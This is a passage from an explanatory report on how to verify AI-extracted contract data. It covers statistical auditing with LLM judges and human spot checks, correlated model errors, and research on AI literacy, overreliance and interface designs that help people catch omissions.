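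The theorem is about measuring the error rate, but a judge can be more useful for finding mistakes to correct. In the example, about 86% of its flags were right, so people who reviewed all 400 flagged answers would find about 340 of the roughly 750 wrong ones. The remaining 400 or so would be among the answers that the judge passed.

### When models make the same mistakes

People often run two models and trust the answers they agree on. Suppose each model gets 7% of 10,000 yes/no answers wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 49 answers, or 0.6% of the answers they agreed on. If the models shared half their mistakes, both would be wrong on 350, or 3.8% of the answers they agreed on. They would also agree on 93% of all answers instead of 87%, which would make the less accurate set of agreed answers look more reliable.

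Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions and found that models often chose the same wrong option. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

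In a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on about 14% of the questions.

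This overlap was measured on exam questions and could be higher or lower on contract tables. Two models may well misread the same ambiguous clause, and both will miss a page that the software never sends them. Prediction-powered inference accounts for shared mistakes because people check some of the answers that the judge passed, so the 16 misses in the example count in full, whatever caused them.

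### How many answers people need to check

Companies often test a judge against a few expert marks and then rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends keeping the human marks in the final estimate and deciding in advance how many to collect. With an unlimited number of AI marks, the minimum is:

human checks needed = checks needed without a judge × (1 − r²)

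Suppose a company would need 200 human checks without an AI judge, and r² is 0.7. With a judge, the minimum is 60 human checks. The company would need 65 if the judge marked 2,000 answers, and 100 would be enough if it marked 400.

An r² of 0.7 is optimistic. Under the conditions set by Dorner and colleagues, r² can be at most 0.5, so the company would need at least 100 human checks. In the contract example it was about 0.35, so the judge could replace at most about a third of the human checks. The company has to estimate r² from a pilot sample, and the estimate could be far off if the pilot is small and contains only a few wrong answers.

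It is better to check more answers where the judge is less reliable, but the saving can be small. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, one with an r² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The best plan is to check 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, checking both groups at the same rate would take about 101 checks.

### Checking risky answers more often

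The saving can be larger when wrong answers are rare and a score gives some idea of which ones they are. Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of views on its site goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. The score affects only a post's chance of selection, and every post has some chance.

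A company could do this with the 336 contracts marked "not found" for change of control, 20 of which have an overlooked clause. Suppose a risk score based on related words puts 56 contracts in a high-risk group that contains 16 of the 20 clauses. The other 280 contracts contain the remaining four. A reviewer has time to read 84 contracts and picks 42 at random from each group.

| Group | Contracts | Read | Clauses the reviewer can expect to find | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
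| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 56 | 42 | 12 | 1.33 | 16 |
| Low risk | 280 | 42 | 0.6 | 6.67 | 4 |
| Total | 336 | 84 | 12.6 | | 20 |

The reviewer can expect to find 12 or 13 overlooked clauses, compared with five in a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate of the total is about as precise as one from 140 randomly chosen contracts.

Without the weights in the fifth column, finding 12.6 clauses in 84 contracts would wrongly suggest that 50 of the 336 contracts had one. The sample also has to include low-risk contracts, because otherwise the estimate would miss the four clauses in that group.

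A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The estimate can still vary a lot, because a single clause found in the low-risk group adds almost seven to the estimated total.

Pinterest uses an AI model to label the sampled posts and compares the model's labels with experts' labels. When a problem is rare, false alarms are the main danger. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to bad content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

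### Checking in stages

Ordinary confidence intervals can mislead a reviewer who checks a few answers, looks at the result and then decides whether to continue. If 5% of the answers in a table are wrong, a single random sample of 59 answers has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who draws up to five such samples, stopping at the first one without errors, has a 22% chance of finding one.

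*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid whenever the reviewer stops. They build on the same betting idea as BARGAIN's test, where the 10% limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $10. The method also sends people more of the items where human marks are hard to predict from the AI judges' marks.

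On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, and the best competing method needed about 1,100. With a random sample whose size is fixed in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of that width takes at most about 385. Being able to stop at any time therefore takes more than twice as many labels, and a company that can plan its checks may not need that flexibility.

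A simpler plan is to check the answers in up to two rounds and divide the 5% risk between them. The reviewer checks 72 random answers, and the table passes if all are right. If exactly one is wrong, the reviewer checks another 38, and the table passes if those are all right. Otherwise, it fails. A table with 5% or more wrong answers has at most a 5% chance of passing, as long as the reviewer sets these rules before checking any answers.

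## Experiments on people who see AI as magical

None of these checks will help a company whose staff are so impressed by an AI tool that they see no need to check it. People who say a tool "feels like magic" may trust it too much. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), the main research on the subject, found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, and attributes this to a sense of magic and awe. It did not measure whether these people check the AI's answers.

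In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, and all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

### Seven studies of who wants to use AI

The first study compared 27 countries. It measured knowledge with an index of AI talent based on job titles, courses and programming activity, and willingness with a late-2021 poll on statements such as whether AI products make life easier. When one country had twice the talent score of another, its agreement was on average about 6 percentage points lower, or 4 points after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. But a country can have many AI specialists while the average person knows little about AI, and the poll took place a year before ChatGPT came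 out.

The other six studies tested individuals with two multiple-choice quizzes. One had 25 questions. It asked what a deepfake is, for example, but also about payment-card security and medical privacy law, so it partly measured knowledge of other subjects. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the 17 questions in the other quiz, one of which asked which of four products does not use AI (a basic calculator).

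The last column of this table, calculated from the published statistics, gives the share of the differences in willingness that quiz scores account for.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 234 students | Would use AI for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
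| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Prefer AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agree with statements in favor of AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Prefer AI to a person for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks | |

The link is consistent but modest. In Study 4, people who answered ten more questions correctly scored about one point lower on the seven-point scale, but quiz scores accounted for only 10% of the differences between people, so a company couldn't predict much about one employee from a quiz.

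### How much of the link runs through magic

In Study 4, participants also rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI seems like wizardry. Tully and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. It works like this:

1. Measure how much the sense of magic falls with each extra correct answer. In Study 4 it fell by 0.09 points.
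2. Among people with the same quiz score, measure how much willingness rises with each extra point of magic. Suppose it rises by 0.2 points.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The result, 0.018, is the part of the fall in willingness that runs through the sense of magic.
4. Repeat the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the participants to get a confidence interval.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, but the published interval for the result of step 3 is 0.01 to 0.03. The whole link was 0.10, so the sense of magic accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of it. Something else explains the rest, unless the seven statements measured the sense of magic poorly.

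Study 5 added four statements about awe, including one about goosebumps, and tested a longer chain in which people who know less about AI find it more magical, feel more awe and so become more willing to use it. This chain accounted for 0.02 to 0.05, about as much as the whole link between knowledge and willingness, which was only 0.04 in that study.

Mediation analysis can't establish causation. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and people who already enjoy using AI may come to see it as magical. A generally enthusiastic person might also score high on magic, awe and willingness without any of the three causing the others.

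To test whether seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to use it, researchers have to change how magical it seems and see whether willingness changes too. The only direct test is a study that Tully and colleagues describe in an appendix. They described AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient" and asked how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. The magical description raised the average answer by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.27. It also didn't clearly strengthen the link between AI knowledge and willingness. A few sentences may be too little to change how magical AI seems, and Tully and colleagues don't report there whether they did.

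### Other explanations for the link

Careless answers could produce some of the same results. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and average near the middle of every scale. If attentive people mostly prefer a human for some task, the random clickers will seem keener on AI. The researchers used attention checks to reduce this problem, but the main analysis in Study 2 included the 42% of students who failed the check. Excluding them did not change the conclusion.

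*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed Study 3 and confirmed the overall link, but found that it varied by tool. For image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps, the predicted chance of never having used the tool was 50% for people with very low quiz scores and 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it was 27% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with the original paper's control variables, so it may be weak rather than absent.

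A tool that reads contracts is more like ChatGPT than like a meditation app, so the weaker result is more relevant. Careless answering could also explain the pattern. Most people had never used the less common tools, so random clicks would make low scorers appear to use them more.

Studies that ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI can suggest the opposite. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people who rated their AI skills highly were more tolerant of writers who used AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, calls the evidence on AI literacy and attitudes nuanced and reports that some studies found computer literacy makes people more accepting. These results don't necessarily contradict the quiz studies, because people who think they know a lot about AI may not do well on a quiz.

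### Does reading contracts seem to need human qualities?

Tully and colleagues expected the link to depend on the task. When AI tells a joke, someone who knows little about AI may think it must have a sense of humor, which would be remarkable. Someone who knows more can explain the joke as pattern matching. Arithmetic doesn't seem to need any human quality, so it shouldn't seem magical to either person.

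Study 7 tested this by randomly assigning people to one of two sets of tasks. One set seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet or caring for people at the end of their lives. The other set had tasks from the same fields that seemed more mechanical, such as checking facts for a news outlet or analyzing medical test results and writing a report. People who knew less about AI were more willing to have it do the first set but less willing to have it do the second. Study 7 did not measure the sense of magic, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. Careless answering could also cause the reversal if attentive people preferred a human for the first set and AI for the second.

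Extracting dates and fees from 400 contracts seems similar to checking facts or analyzing test results. If people see it that way, those who know least about AI should be less keen on the tool. But deciding whether an unusual clause covers a change of control takes interpretation, which many people may think of as human, so their interest in the tool could differ even between columns of the same table. None of the tasks in Study 7 involved legal documents, so the paper doesn't show how people would react to either kind of work.

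Getting 10,000 answers in an afternoon could also inspire awe, which psychologists usually describe as a response to something so vast that it goes beyond a person's understanding of the world. The seven studies didn't test this, because they varied the kind of task but not its size or speed.

### Willingness to use AI is not trust in its answers

People can use AI heavily and still have calibrated trust in it, meaning trust that rises and falls with how often the tool is right. For example, a lawyer can use AI on every contract and still check a proper sample of the answers. None of the seven studies compared people's trust with the accuracy of an AI's answers.

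Study 2 came closest to measuring whether people check AI's work. For each assignment, students could choose to have AI write it and then "fact check it to fix any errors", or to submit the AI's text as written. But the researchers averaged all the options into one score, so the published results don't show whether students who knew less about AI were more likely to skip the fact-check. The data are public, so someone could analyze them to answer this question.

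In Study 5, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared it more. A separate survey of 203 people found no clear link between knowledge and ratings of capability. A discussion question in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) credits the paper with the idea that stressing AI's magic may make consumers overestimate it. The paper's results don't show this, though it may be true. The capability ratings covered whether AI could do things such as pilot a plane, but not how often it makes mistakes, so someone could rate AI as less capable than other people do and still trust its answers too much.

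### Research on awe, excitement and overreliance

It is plausible that seeing AI as magical leads people to rely on it too much, and Seibel and Maier (2026) turn this idea into a testable model in *Perceived Mystique In Generative AI*. In the model, people who believe AI has powers beyond those of an algorithm may feel awe and rely on it too much, or feel threatened and avoid it. The abstract reports no results.

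The best evidence on the same side comes from *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The odds of high trust in AI output (the number of people with high trust divided by the number without it) were about nine times as high among people who were very or extremely excited about AI as among those who weren't excited. The researchers adjusted for how useful people found AI, how much they used it and how much it worried them. The survey can't show whether excitement causes trust, and it didn't test whether the trust was excessive. The most excited people were not clearly less likely than the unexcited to say that AI often makes mistakes.

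High trust may in turn lead people to accept wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant and sometimes showed "cognitive surrender", meaning they accepted its answers uncritically. In one experiment with 485 people, reliance on the assistant stayed strong when half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. These experiments support a link from trust to overreliance, but they don't show whether awe leads to trust.

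Some of the best evidence on the other side predates today's AI models. *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* (Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, 2010) reports two experiments on how six positive emotions affect people's response to persuasive messages. Eager anticipation and amusement tended to make weak arguments more persuasive, while awe made them less persuasive. If the same holds for AI, an excited user would be more likely than an awed user to accept a poor answer.

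These two results may not carry over to contract tools, because the experiments used persuasive messages and laboratory findings on awe have not always replicated. In one study from *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, 570 people did a writing task. The task produced awe in the group assigned to feel it, but had no significant effect on any outcome, including belief in the supernatural and tolerance of uncertainty. The study did not test persuasion, but it is a reason not to expect a brief feeling of awe to change behavior much.

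Studies conflict on whether teaching people about AI prevents overreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint co-written by Jaan Aru, which that study cites, found that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Warnings may also have little effect. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its advice on diagnoses. The review also finds that few studies have directly examined how consumers check AI advice in real settings.

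### Experts who are impressed by AI

The quizzes measured knowledge of AI, not of the subject the AI is working on. A lawyer with 20 years of experience in contracts might do badly on them and find the tool's speed astonishing, but still notice at once that it has confused a payment deadline with a notice period.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni suggests that people who understand AI well, such as programmers, can also find it magical, but out of passion for the technology rather than wonder at how it works. Longoni said this was an opinion and not a finding of the paper.

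There is some evidence that knowing the subject helps people judge AI's answers. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting an AI's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. The correlation was 0.37, so programming knowledge accounted for about 14% of the variation in this skill. The study was small (about 50 students, judging by its statistics) and did not measure awe.

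Experts still have to notice that something needs checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses made by AI. They started by looking at what the AI had done, and didn't examine whether the results made sense until something seemed off. A false "not found" in a contract table gives an expert very little to notice. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, and a "not found" answer takes the most effort to check. An expert may therefore catch many wrong values but accept most of the omissions, whether or not they see AI as magical.

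### What "feels like magic" reveals

A lawyer's remark that a contract tool feels like magic is good evidence that the tool impressed them. Like the STAIRS lawyers' satisfaction with their searches, it is very little help in judging recall, and it is weak evidence that the lawyer trusts the tool too much. A manager would learn more by asking how many "not found" answers the lawyer had checked against the full contract.

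An experiment could test the remark by giving lawyers the same contract table with a few planted mistakes, including a false "not found". Researchers would describe the tool as astonishing to a random half of the lawyers and in plain terms to the rest, then ask everyone how magical it seemed and record which answers each lawyer checked. If half the lawyers normally caught the false "not found", the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%.

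## What users check in practice: Anthropic's study of 9,830 conversations

To learn whether people trust a tool too much, researchers have to look at what people do with its answers, not how impressed they are. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right. Someone with calibrated trust would accept most of the party names in a contract table but check the annual values, which models get wrong much more often.

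Researchers measure this with two rates. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer accepts | 40 | 931 | 971 |
| Reviewer rejects | 10 | 19 | 29 |
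| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 2% of the right ones. If the tool is right 95% of the time, they accept 97% of its answers overall. Their acceptance rate is close to the tool's accuracy even though they miss most of its mistakes.

Some people who accept a correct AI answer would have known it anyway. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) accounts for this by asking people for their own answer first, then looking at what they do when the AI disagrees.

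Asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for measuring these rates. Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, explains in *From Process to Evidence* that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and that a lawyer who distrusts a tool may still accept its answers because the deadline is tomorrow. Williams adds that nobody has measured how likely lawyers are to catch legal AI's mistakes.

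### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports how often people showed signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. The researchers started from a list of 24 behaviors they consider part of using AI well, 11 of which are visible in a chat. A Claude model then marked each of the 11 as present or absent in each conversation, so a user who questioned one figure out of fifty counted the same as one who questioned all fifty.

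In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but showed fewer signs of checking:

| Behavior | Difference when Claude produced an artifact, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
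| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

The drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error for groups of this size is at most about 3 points. They are also a little surprising, because users refined artifacts more often, and refining usually went with more checking. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work were four times as likely to point out missing context as those who didn't, and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Part of the link between refining and checking may come from length, though, because a longer conversation gives users more chances to do both.

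### Why fewer visible checks may not mean less care

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It offers two other explanations. One is that the tasks differ, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about the law. The other is that people may check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or sending the draft to a colleague.

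The second explanation is especially important for contract tables because a reviewer has to open the contracts to check the answers. A law firm that checked every cell could look the same in Anthropic's data as one that checked none.

Marking errors could also account for some of the drop. Anthropic doesn't report comparing the AI model's marks with human ones. If the model misses more checks in conversations full of code, that would explain part of the difference between the two groups.

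Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by giving people a report that contains a factual mistake. A random half would see it as plain chat text and the rest as a finished document, and everyone could check it however they liked. If fewer people caught the mistake in the finished document, its appearance would be the reason. Until someone does this, the index is only a reason to suspect that polish discourages checking.

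### How experienced users say they check

In September 2026, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* followed up with interviews, which could cover checks made outside the chat. An AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for Anthropic's courses. About half (51%) said they checked Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, a software test, a colleague or another AI. A tenth of those people combined several checks.

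Among the 62 people who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was not knowing enough about the subject. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Anthropic had expected the main obstacle to be lack of time.

Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, averaging 3.9 for knowing when to check, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. The differences are small, but the order makes sense, since an omission leaves nothing to look at. Similarly, Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a free lookup tool can catch a citation to a nonexistent case in an AI-written brief, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice that the AI dropped a strong argument.

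These were keen users, about two-thirds of whom used AI every day, and they may have described their best habits. The finding about time probably doesn't carry over to the 400 supplier contracts, because a contracts lawyer knows what a change-of-control clause is but doesn't have eight weeks to check 10,000 answers.

People seem to become more careful after discovering a mistake they had missed. Participants gave 18 accounts of such mistakes, and half of those people had changed how they worked. Some now make Claude quote the source text before it gives an answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, among 380 law students surveyed in India, those who had come across fabricated citations also said they checked more often. A missed clause is less likely to have this effect because the user may never find out about it, just as the lawyers in the 1985 study never noticed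 what their searches had missed.

### People check more when checking is easy

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong answers, which interviews can't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each maze had four possible exits. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

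In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, highlighting the route made no clear difference. In the largest ones, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help. In a test with 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

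Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A "not found" cell takes more effort to check than a cell that quotes its clause, just as the largest maze in their study took more effort to check with no route highlighted than with one.

The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people report it. In an experiment closer to contract work, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each figure they marked as wrong. A company could avoid this by letting reviewers flag an answer with one click and having someone else correct it.

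People who had said they were skeptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the mistakes. That makes skeptics good candidates for checking a table, though the study didn't test whether making someone more skeptical would help. Unlike in the mazes, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so a company can't count on them to make reviewers careful.

### Longer explanations and irrelevant citations

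An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three older models and asked how likely each was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence scores would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

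Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so a lawyer reading about a familiar clause might do better.

Links to sources have a different effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with an AI answer, and some answers included an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

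| What people saw | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why people accepted so many wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more of both. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation undid most of the benefit of the sources.

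But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them. So even people who clicked usually accepted the mistake. The sources in this test were also real and relevant, while AI citations are sometimes fake or irrelevant.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. They let 303 people ask a chatbot anything and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had citations that matched the question, and others had ones taken at random from other people's questions. Both kinds raised trust, though the random ones raised it less, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

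Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%, even though hovering over a citation counted as a check. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations. A link from the governing-law column to a clause about postal addresses would therefore reassure most readers, but not the few who open it.

Research on which answers people prefer has found mixed effects of citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares AI search tools by users' votes, irrelevant citations increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did, so users can mistake an irrelevant citation for support. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations, as long as they were more diverse.

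### Law students checking court files

The experiment closest to contract review used real court files. If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. In California, court staff then check the file against a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that assesses whether each requirement is met and links its answer to highlighted quotes in the file.

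They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 files, which averaged about 55 pages, and had up to ten minutes per file. Those with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, show where the improvement came from:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmet requirements caught, out of 105 | 81 | 87 |
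| False alarms | about 154 | about 84 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of unmet requirements that students caught rose only from 77% to 83%, which could be due to chance. For two of the seven requirements, students with the assistant caught one or two fewer cases.

With the assistant's help, the students were more accurate than the assistant alone on four requirements, equally accurate on two and less accurate on one, so they didn't simply copy it. The figures count problems in the files, not mistakes by the AI, so they don't give the two rates that define calibrated trust. The study also lasted only four hours, and people may check less after months of mostly correct answers.

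If the assistant finds too little evidence for a requirement, it flags the requirement for a person to review. The VA's tool needed a similar rule for missing fields. In a contract table, this kind of rule suits terms that nearly every contract contains, such as governing law, but not change of control.

### Four designs that could improve checking

| Design | Has anyone tested it on people? | Can it reveal omissions? |
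| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the source passage | Yes, including with law students | No, because a "not found" has no passage |
| Random checks assigned by the system | Only related designs | Yes, if the reviewer reads the whole contract |
| Planted errors | Apparently not with AI-extracted answers | Yes, if some of them are false "not found" answers |
| An estimated error rate beside the results | Only a related design | It can show roughly how many there are, but not where |

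Links to the source passage have the best evidence behind them, and they save time. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues) reports an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal complaints cut task time by 30%. A link should open the contract at the exact words, since most people won't search a page for them.

For a "not found" cell, the software could show the passages that came closest to matching. A reviewer who saw a clause headed "Assignment" on page 41 might recognize it in seconds as a change-of-control clause. This would make some false "not found" answers easy to catch, but not those where the model never received the page. The approach seems to be untested.

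The software could pick random cells for the reviewer to check, including "not found" answers, and hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered their own. Williams argues that reviewing an AI-written document can't reveal omissions even in principle, because finding them requires redoing the work. With a table, which covers a fixed set of contracts, redoing a random part of the work is enough to estimate the omissions in the rest.

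The statistics of random sampling are well established, but how people would respond to assigned checks is less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of designs that force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they did best with the designs they liked least. Anthropic has tried an add-on that prompts users to pause and check complex work. The company reports "directional evidence" from a few organizations that such pauses help, but gives no figures.

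A written rule is a weaker substitute. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams describes, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing fabricated material. Software that assigns the checks at least records who completed them.

The VA could have used planted contracts to test its tool, and planted errors can test the reviewer. The software changes some right answers to wrong ones, counts how many the reviewer catches, and restores the right answers afterward. Reviewers should know that the table contains planted errors, but not where they are.

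Suppose the software changes 20 correctly found change-of-control clauses to "not found" and mixes them in with the 84 contracts marked "not found" that a reviewer is already reading. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20, or 60%, and also finds 5 clauses that the AI really missed. At that catch rate, the AI probably missed about 8 clauses in the 84 contracts and about 33 in all 336, which lowers estimated recall from 75% to about 64%. The correction is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. These planted errors also add ten hours of reading, whereas a planted wrong value takes only two minutes to check.

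Planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI reviewers would find 100 errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. The first set was so easy that the models caught almost everything, and making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For a contract table, the equivalent is to blank out answers that came from oddly worded clauses instead of obvious ones.

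The closest test of showing an estimated error rate beside the results is by Steyvers and colleagues, who also had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the answers' reliability better in those cases, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A lawyer with the contract at hand could look up the right answer, so the same information might be more useful to them.

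The rate should come from checks by people, and each important column needs its own rate, because an average would hide the worst columns. A note above the change-of-control column could read, "We found 64 clauses, and about 4 are wrong. We probably missed 8 to 42 more." That range comes from the same sample of 84 contracts and isn't corrected for clauses the reviewer missed. A lawyer preparing for a sale would learn from the note that the list is incomplete.
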